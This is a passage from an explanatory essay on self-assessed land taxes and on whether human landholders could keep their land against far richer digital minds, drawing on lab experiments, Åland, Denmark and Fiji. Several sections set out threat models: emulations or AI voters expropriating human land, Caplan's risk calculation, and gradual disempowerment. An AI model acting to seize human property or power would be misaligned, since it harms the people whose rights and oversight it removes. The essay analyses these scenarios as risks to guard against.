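The sellers could talk to each other by text. If all four declared very high prices, the chance of a sale would fall to zero and so would everyone's tax. But in the chat logs, only three of the 30 groups discussed this advantage, and only one worked out that it could avoid the tax entirely. Most sellers assumed the point was to sell for more than the land was worth to them, and agreed on a total the buyer would probably accept. Leaving out one group in which everybody asked for at least a million, sellers overstated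 their land's value by about 42,000 each.

This overstatement casts some doubt on the claim that the tax would lead people to declare their true values. It also suggests that human landholders might carry over habits from ordinary bargaining and pay more tax than they needed to. In the experiment, overstating rarely prevented a sale because the projects were usually worth far more than the land. DeSantis and colleagues redistributed the tax as a bonus to sellers in other groups, so a high tax bill couldn't ruin the sellers as a whole.

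The division of the gains also matters to human sellers. In ordinary bargaining, buyers as a group received only about 5% of the total gain, and most of them lost money. With declared prices, buyers received two thirds of the gain. The sellers' total fell by about a fifth, but the fall was not statistically significant and may have been chance. DeSantis and colleagues regard the new division as more equal, which is reasonable when buyers and sellers start out as equals. It would be less attractive if the buyers were already much richer.

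#### Was it the tax that helped?

The rise from 41% to 92% of the possible gains overstates the case for the tax. Under the declared-price rules, sellers dealt with a computer program that never gave up, and the process finished in one round. In ordinary bargaining, human buyers gave up early on a quarter of the worthwhile projects. DeSantis and colleagues calculate that the cost of delay alone explains 47% of the difference in gains.

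Ordinary bargaining also did unusually badly in this experiment. Half of the worthwhile projects failed, compared with an average of 9.8% in the earlier laboratory studies that DeSantis and colleagues review, although the worst of those reached 59.4%. The tax may therefore help less where bargaining works well.

*Laboratory Experiments of Land Assembly Without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2022), a later study by the same researchers, made a fairer comparison. Sellers in the control group also declared prices, but those prices did not affect their tax. One taxed group faced a complicated formula designed to encourage honest prices, and the other paid a flat rate. Both taxes led to more completed projects and larger total gains than in the control group, but the improvements were either statistically insignificant or temporary.

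Much of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from replacing several rounds of haggling with a single declared price. A government could get some of that benefit without the tax, for example by inviting landowners to publish prices at which they would sell. Supporters of the tax would reply that owners in real life can leave their land off such a list, and that a simple afternoon experiment can't reproduce the years of delay that holdouts cause in a city.

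The formula for encouraging honest prices would also be hard to use outside the laboratory. The experimenters knew the range of values the buyer might place on the land because they had chosen it. DeSantis and colleagues acknowledge that a government would have to estimate the chance of a sale for every piece of land, and that owners would have to trust its estimates. With digital bidders, those estimates might be out of date within weeks, since each improvement in software or chips could change what a site was worth to them.

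### How rich the buyers were

None of these cases involved a much richer population bidding for people's homes. The governments of New Zealand and Taiwan could outspend almost any landowner, but each was a single buyer with political reasons for restraint. Both also wanted to move land to people who had less of it, whereas digital minds buying sites from farmers would move it the other way. New Zealand divided Cheviot among smaller farmers. In a separate 1953 reform, Taiwan made landlords sell most farmland they held above three hectares at two and a half times the value of its yearly main crop, then resold it to tenants at the same price.

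In the 2018 experiment, the buyer's highest possible value was only two and a half times what four typical plots were worth to their sellers, compared with ten times in the running example. The students earned about $24 on average and had no other expenses to cover with it. The experiment therefore can't show what people do when the tax on a safe price is more than their income, which is the main threat to human landholders.

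Researchers could test that part fairly cheaply. They could have some buyers value the land at ten times what the sellers do, and give each seller a fixed income to cover both tax and living costs. Over many rounds, they could see how many sellers kept their land, and whether a tax rate tied to turnover rose as the others left. They could also let the players vote on the rate, since Taiwanese landowners got their rate lowered. The experiment would still leave out attachment to a real home, and a buyer that thinks thousands of times faster than the seller would be the hardest thing to imitate.

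## Rules that could keep humans on their land, and whether they would last

A society could adopt the tax and still keep human landholders on their land. It could exempt some land, tax homes at a low rate, bar digital minds from bidding on certain sites, or refund the tax to these landholders. Any of these rules could help the owner of the example site, but only while a government enforced it, and digital minds might one day choose the government.

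### Exemptions and low rates for homes

The Overcoming Bias reader who objected that the tax would favour people who don't mind moving also suggested exempting primary residences. An owner who pays no tax on her home can declare a price of a billion at no cost, so the exemption would let her refuse any offer for it.

The exemption might not save the rest of her land. Suppose it covered her house and a fifth of the example site, and every part of the site was equally valuable. Keeping the digital bidder off the other four fifths would still cost her 46,667 a year. She has 30,000 left after living costs, so she could keep the whole site only if nearly half of it was exempt.

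Losing the taxed part might raise her income. If she sold it for all it was worth to the bidder, 666,667, she would earn 33,333 a year in interest, compared with the 8,000 the land used to bring in. Exempting a plot just big enough to live on would therefore suit someone who wanted to stay in her house, but not someone who wanted to keep farming.

The owner of an exempt site pays nothing to the public, whereas a digital owner of the whole site would pay 58,333 a year. If only humans shared the revenue, other humans would bear that loss. The exemption would also bring back holdouts, since a developer who needed fifty adjoining plots might find an exempt house on every one.

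A digital mind could get around the rule by paying a caretaker to live beside its computers and registering the whole site as the caretaker's home. To prevent this, a government could let each person register only one home, limit its size, and tax any part of it used for another purpose.

A low tax rate for homes would leave owners some reason to sell. It would work best if anyone who bought a home for another use had to pay the full rate, because that would lower bids. With a 1% tax on all land, the owner would pay 16,667 a year to keep the digital bidder out. If the rate were 1% for homes and 7% for computing sites, the bidder would offer at most 833,333, and the owner would pay only 8,333 a year.

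Let r be the interest rate, t the full tax rate, B the rival's site rent and D the owner's income after living costs. The highest home rate she could afford is

D(r + t)/B

In the example, this is 3.6%. If digital minds learned to earn 1 million a year from the site, it would fall to 0.36%. A government that relied on a low rate would have to keep cutting the rate as digital minds became more productive.

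### Land reserved for humans

A government could also let only humans bid on some land. The owner would then compete with people who could use the site about as well as she could, and her tax would be 5,833. But she could no longer sell to a digital mind, so the site would be worth 83,333 instead of 833,333, and she would get 750,000 less if she sold. Society would also lose the extra 90,000 a year that the digital mind could have earned there. Reserving remote land that digital minds barely wanted would cost much less, but its owners would also need less protection.

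Restricting ownership alone would not work, because a human investor could afford to bid 833,333 for the site by renting it to a digital mind for 100,000 a year. Places that already reserve land for certain people have faced similar loopholes.

#### Åland

Åland is a group of Swedish-speaking islands that belongs to Finland. The Parliament of Finland's *Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (1991) exempts people who have a "right of domicile" from the limits on acquiring land there. Children who live in Åland and hold Finnish citizenship get this right if either parent has it. Other Finnish citizens can apply after living in Åland for five years, if they speak Swedish well enough. The limits apply to the right to use land as well as to full ownership, so outsiders can't get around them simply by renting.

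Åland's right of domicile was meant to keep the land in local hands, according to Åland Living's *The Right of Domicile*, a guide for people moving to the islands. Anyone who lives outside Åland for more than five years loses the right. But people without the right can still usually own shares in a housing company, as Åland Living's *Buy property* explains, and the islands' government nearly always gives a permit to someone who wants land for their own residence.

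#### Denmark

Denmark's rules depend on a buyer's ties to the country instead of their nationality. According to the Danish Department of Civil Affairs' *Frequently asked questions*, people can buy property freely if they live permanently in Denmark or have lived there for a total of five years at any time. Citizens of other EU countries can generally buy a home to live in, but holiday homes are harder to get. Applicants for a holiday home have to describe their connection to Denmark and list their previous holidays there. The law firm Advodan's guide, *Purchasing a holiday home in Denmark*, adds that the authorities approve only one holiday home per buyer.

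People who get permission to buy a home in Denmark on condition that they live in it generally have to sell it if they move out, and they need permission to rent it out. A similar condition would stop the human investor from renting the example site to a digital mind.

#### Fiji

Groups of indigenous Fijians, known as iTaukei, own about 91% of Fiji's land, according to the iTaukei Land Trust Board, which manages it for them. The board can lease the land to outsiders but can sell it only to the State, and only for public purposes.

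Governments once used that exception to move land into private ownership. One government converted iTaukei land at Momi into State land and then into freehold, according to a former attorney-general whose remarks fijivillage reported. Frank Bainimarama says in FBC News' *No other constitution protected iTaukei land* that private parties bought land at Momi and Denarau after such conversions. Sitiveni Rabuka, whose government had used these "land swaps", defended them as a lawful way to enable development. Fiji's 2013 constitution now forbids permanent sales of iTaukei land to anyone but the State, which must return land it no longer needs.

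iTaukei groups own their land, but the State owns the minerals in it. For gold, for instance, the State charges a royalty of 5% of the value and passes 80% of that to the landowners, who end up with 4% of the value. The TLTB considers this unfair and wants the law changed. A government could likewise let humans keep their land but sell digital minds the right to its sunlight or underground heat.

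#### Applying such rules to digital minds

These laws test for things that human outsiders find hard to acquire, but digital minds might acquire them easily. A digital mind running a thousand times faster than a person would experience five years in less than two days, and could presumably learn Swedish in much less time. A copy might claim its original's right of domicile, as a child can claim a parent's. An emulation of a Danish person would remember a lifetime of holidays in Denmark. A law meant to reserve land for biological humans would therefore have to say so explicitly and count residence in calendar years.

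If the law barred digital minds from owning land, they could still pay humans to buy it for them. Inspectors would struggle to discover these private contracts, but they could see the power lines and cooling equipment that a building full of computers needs. A rule about land use would therefore be easier to enforce than one about who really owns the land.

### Refund pools

Hanson's proposal on Overcoming Bias would return the tax to groups of owners with roughly the same wealth and other social characteristics. Digital minds would still be free to bid.

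How much this would help the example owner depends on how many of her neighbours also attract digital bidders. Suppose she shares a pool with nine similar owners, and all ten sites attract digital bidders. Each owner declares 833,333, pays 58,333 and gets the same amount back, so all ten can stay at no net cost. If only her site attracts a digital bidder, the other nine pay 5,833 each, every member gets a refund of 11,083, and she still pays 47,250 after the refund. She could afford to stay only if at least five of the ten owners, including her, faced digital bidders.

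The table compares the rules for the example site. It assumes that a digital buyer would pay the full 7% and that all the rules would work as intended.

| Rule | Owner's net cost of staying, per year | Most she could sell for |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 58,333 | 833,333 |
| Whole site exempt while she lives there | 0 | 833,333 |
| 1% tax on homes | 8,333 | 833,333 |
| Only humans may buy or use the site | 5,833 | 83,333 |
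| Pool of ten, all facing digital bidders | 0 | 833,333 |
| Pool of ten, only she faces one | 47,250 | 833,333 |

A pool also weakens the tax slightly. If an owner in a pool of ten adds 100,000 to her declared price, she pays 7,000 more and gets 700 of it back. In a pool of two, she would get half of it back. Hanson wants pools large enough to give people strong reasons to declare honestly, but small enough to discourage groups from colluding to reduce their payments at outsiders' expense.

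He worries that a community, such as stamp collectors, might agree to declare low prices and shun anyone who bought at those prices. That tactic would protect human landholders poorly, since a digital mind that wanted a site for its computers might not care about being shunned.

High prices would be more useful to them. If all ten owners declared 833,333 before any digital mind bid, it would cost them nothing on balance, and the high prices would already be in place when one did. But each owner would be tempted to declare less, pay less tax and still share in what the others paid. Since all the tax money would go back to the pools, none would be left for a general dividend.

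The pool would need strict membership rules. If ninety copies of one digital mind each bought a worthless scrap of land and joined, the refund would fall from 58,333 to 5,833, and nearly all the human owners' tax would go to the copies. A revenue dividend would face the same counting problem.

### Whether digital minds would respect human property

Hanson has suggested that even if emulated minds had the power to take humans' property, they might be reluctant to do so if they relied on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems and kept direct social ties to humans. In a 2016 exchange on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes him as saying "a reasonable hope is that ordinary humans become the retirees" of a world of emulated minds.

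Caplan replies that even a small risk could add up quickly, because emulations would live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he calculates, the chance in a human year would be about 40%. That corresponds to roughly a hundred generations:

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

Hanson answered that he had only pointed to a reasonable hope, which isn't the same as telling people not to worry. He also said he could predict little about what would happen after the era of emulations. Caplan asked him what was wrong with the calculation.

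The calculation assumes that each generation decides afresh with the same odds. But generations would share laws and habits, and one digital mind could live through many generations. Suppose nine societies in ten are certain never to expropriate humans, while the tenth has a 5% chance of doing so in each generation. The risk in the first generation is again 0.5%, but the risk over a hundred generations is only about 10%, because it cannot exceed the chance of being in the tenth society.

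The risk could also grow. If it began at 0.5% per generation and doubled every 25 generations, perhaps because humans mattered less and less to the economy, the chance of expropriation within a hundred generations would be about 85%. Nobody knows which of the three patterns is right, but Caplan's point about speed applies to all of them, because humans might have only months to respond to changes that took centuries from the emulations' point of view.

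#### Digital voters

If digital minds could vote, they could take human land without breaking any laws. Participants in one online debate disagreed about whether digital minds would do this. A pessimist imagined 8 billion economically useless humans sharing a political system with 8 trillion AIs that did all the work. An ordinary flat could hold several hundred racks of computers, so its owner could not afford a land tax based on that use. AI voters could set taxes on land, or even on atoms, so high that humans died out.

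The optimist replied that any group that did this would invite others to do the same to it. Secure property benefits everyone if nobody knows who will be powerful later and people either dislike risk or gain from trade and investment. Societies today let small groups such as the Amish keep their land.

The pessimist pointed out that young people could gain by seizing the wealth of the retired. They don't, partly because they care about their parents and expect to retire themselves, and partly because it would be hard to organise. Digital minds would never become biological humans, might not care about them, and could probably organise very well.

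The optimist's argument is stronger when humans own little land. Suppose digital minds seize all human land and divide it in proportion to what they already own. If humans had 1% of the land, each digital owner's holdings would grow by about 1%. An owner who cares only about its expected holdings would support the seizure only if the precedent added less than one percentage point to its own risk of losing everything. If humans had half the land, the seizure would double each digital owner's holdings, and the same owner would accept an added risk of up to 50 percentage points.

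The argument also assumes that an attack on human property would make digital owners feel less safe. If the law already treated human land as a separate category, they might not see the abolition of human land ownership as a precedent for their own land. Exemptions and reserved land would create such a category, but ownership on the same terms for everybody would not.

### Losing influence gradually

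Human landholders could lose their protection even if no one decided to take their land. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states have looked after people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill all these roles, elections might continue but matter less, and protest would no longer threaten a state that had automated its police and army.

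Kulveit and colleagues also warn that using the state to solve an economic problem can make people more dependent on the state. If people live on money that the government collects from AI, the government gains influence over them and they lose their economic influence over it. Exempting human land from the tax would create a similar dependence. The owner of the example site would keep it only because officials chose not to charge her 58,333 a year, and they could threaten to start charging her.

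Critics think this account is too gloomy. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), Tyler Cowen says that a lone individual today has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to plunder law-abiding people. He doubts that American and Chinese AIs would work together against humans, and expects checks and balances to last. This is a fair objection to fears of a coordinated seizure. It is less reassuring for landholders under the self-assessed tax, because a single rich bidder, acting alone, can make a site too expensive for its owner to keep.

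The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans would still own capital by default and could hire AI to invest it. If AIs earned wages, competition between them might push those wages down to subsistence, or humans could tax them at more than 50%. Unless the AIs were misaligned (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend), a few humans would probably become very powerful, rather than all humans losing power. This may make little difference to a farmer, because those few could own the companies that bid for her land.

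Humans could also keep formal ownership of their land and investments but lose control over them if AIs managed them on their behalf. Britain's tax office, for example, still collects revenue in the name of the monarch, who no longer decides how it is spent.

Arbel and colleagues accept that the companies they want AIs to run might come to own a large part of the economy. They expect humans to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. They also propose taxing the companies' profits to help people who lose their jobs. Human landholders could rely on their political power only if digital minds did not also get the vote, or if humans could still block changes once they were outnumbered.

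#### Resistance and recovery

People might fight back long before they lost control. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing changes that reinforce one another while leaving out the opposition they would provoke. He expects people to organise, form attachments and react against threats to their freedom, and thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause major conflict.

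There is already some evidence that landowners resist in this way. Taiwanese owners used their political influence to get their tax reduced, and some Kentucky farmers have refused very high offers from an AI company. But resistance works best while governments still need people's votes and cooperation. On this view, humans would have the best chance of getting strong protections for their land before digital minds became rich enough to want it.

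Humans could lose their land without losing power for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. Humans who had sold most of their land would not meet that definition if they could still vote to abolish the tax and to fund buying new sites, but they would if digital minds had to approve any change and would always refuse.

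### Whether a government would keep its promise

A promise to leave human land alone becomes more tempting to break as the land becomes more valuable. Lukyanov and Ly (2026), in *Taxing Capital to Protect It*, study a similar problem with investment. A government announces its taxes, people invest, and an executive then decides whether to seize the income left after tax. Some executives always keep the government's promise. An opportunist breaks it if the prize is larger than the value of a good reputation:

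ξ(1 − τ)rK > βΔ

Here rK is the income from capital, τ is the tax on it, and ξ is the share of the after-tax income that the executive can reach. On the right, Δ is the future benefit of keeping a good reputation, and β is how much the executive cares about the future.

A higher tax can protect investors because it leaves less to seize. Suppose an investment earns 100, the executive can seize whatever is left after tax, and a good reputation is worth 60 to the executive today. With a 20% tax, the executive seizes the remaining 80. With a 50% tax, only 50 is left, so the executive keeps the promise not to seize it, and the investor gets 50 instead of nothing. Lukyanov and Ly show that when a government raises the tax on capital and cuts the tax on wages to keep revenue the same, opportunists become more likely to keep their promises. This holds under certain conditions, chiefly that the tax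 on wages is below the rate that would raise the most money.

The same reasoning suggests that exempt human land would be a tempting target. If a digital owner pays 58,333 in tax on a site rent of 100,000 a year, only 41,667 is left for anyone else to take. Whoever captured a human owner's exempt site would get the full 100,000.

However, the model covers investment income, not land. Lukyanov and Ly say their result may not hold if the executive can take the asset itself. The model also assumes that tax revenue is safe in the public budget, which might not be true if digital minds controlled the government. So the model can't show that a self-assessed tax would make human land safer.

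Lukyanov and Ly note that an executive who resists a small temptation has passed an easy test. Similarly, a government that respects human ownership while a site can earn only 10,000 a year gives people little reason to trust that it will still do so when digital minds could earn 100,000 there. Concern for its reputation might not restrain the government much either, if the investors it wanted to impress were digital minds that did not expect it to treat them as it treated humans.

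### Whether people would notice a repeal

An exemption from the tax would be easier to remove quietly than ordinary ownership, because rising bids could erode the exemption without a government repealing it. Suppose the first 1 million of a home's declared price is free of the 7% tax. The owner of the example site declares 833,333 and pays nothing. If bids rise by 10% a year, they pass 1 million in the second year. By the sixth, with the exemption still at 1 million, she would owe about 33,000 a year to keep bidders out, more than the 30,000 she can spare.

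Officials could also narrow the definition of a home, reduce the area it covers, or move some homes into a higher-rate category. Each change might affect too few people to attract attention. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that AI might come to write and interpret laws too complicated for people to follow without its help. Human owners would then have to rely on an AI to tell them whether their protection had changed.

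To force sales from people with ordinary ownership, a government would have to set up a register, make everyone declare a price, and give buyers a new legal right. Owners would notice these changes, and digital landowners would also have a reason to object if the changes applied to their land. But ordinary ownership can also weaken quietly, because officials can raise the property tax on human land by valuing it at what digital minds would pay.

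A government can change the rules around protected land without changing who owns it, as Fiji did. The *iTaukei Land Trust (Budget Amendment) Act 2021* (Parliament of Fiji, 2021) removed the need for the land board's consent to mortgages on leases of iTaukei land. The next parliament voted to reverse this in April 2023, twenty months after it took effect (Raqio and Kumar, 2023, *iTaukei Land Trust Budget Amendment Act repealed without any contribution from Opposition*). The *iTaukei Land Trust (Amendment) Bill 2023* (Parliament of Fiji, 2023) had to include a special rule for mortgages that lenders had registered in the meantime. If digital minds acted very quickly, they could acquire a lot of land during such a short lapse in protection.

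Åland has much stronger protection against quiet changes. Finland can amend the autonomy act only if its parliament follows the procedure for changing the constitution and two thirds of the votes in the Åland Parliament are in favour. Only people with the right of domicile can vote in elections to the Åland Parliament, so the people who benefit from the land rules can block their repeal, even though they are a small minority in Finland.

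That system has lasted in various forms since the early 1920s. After a dispute over who should own the islands, the League of Nations gave them to Finland in 1921 on condition that Finland protect the islanders' language and customs. Denmark's limits on holiday homes also have an outside guarantee, in a special protocol that Denmark negotiated with the EU, according to *Property purchase*, a guide by the law firm Globe Advokater.

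Humans could ask for a similar veto over changes to their property rights, whether they had exemptions or ordinary ownership. It would prevent a digital majority from lawfully changing the rules without humans' knowledge, but it would not stop a majority willing to ignore the law, and humans might have no powerful outsider to appeal to. The veto would also fail if digital minds could qualify as members of the protected group, as newcomers to Åland can after five years.
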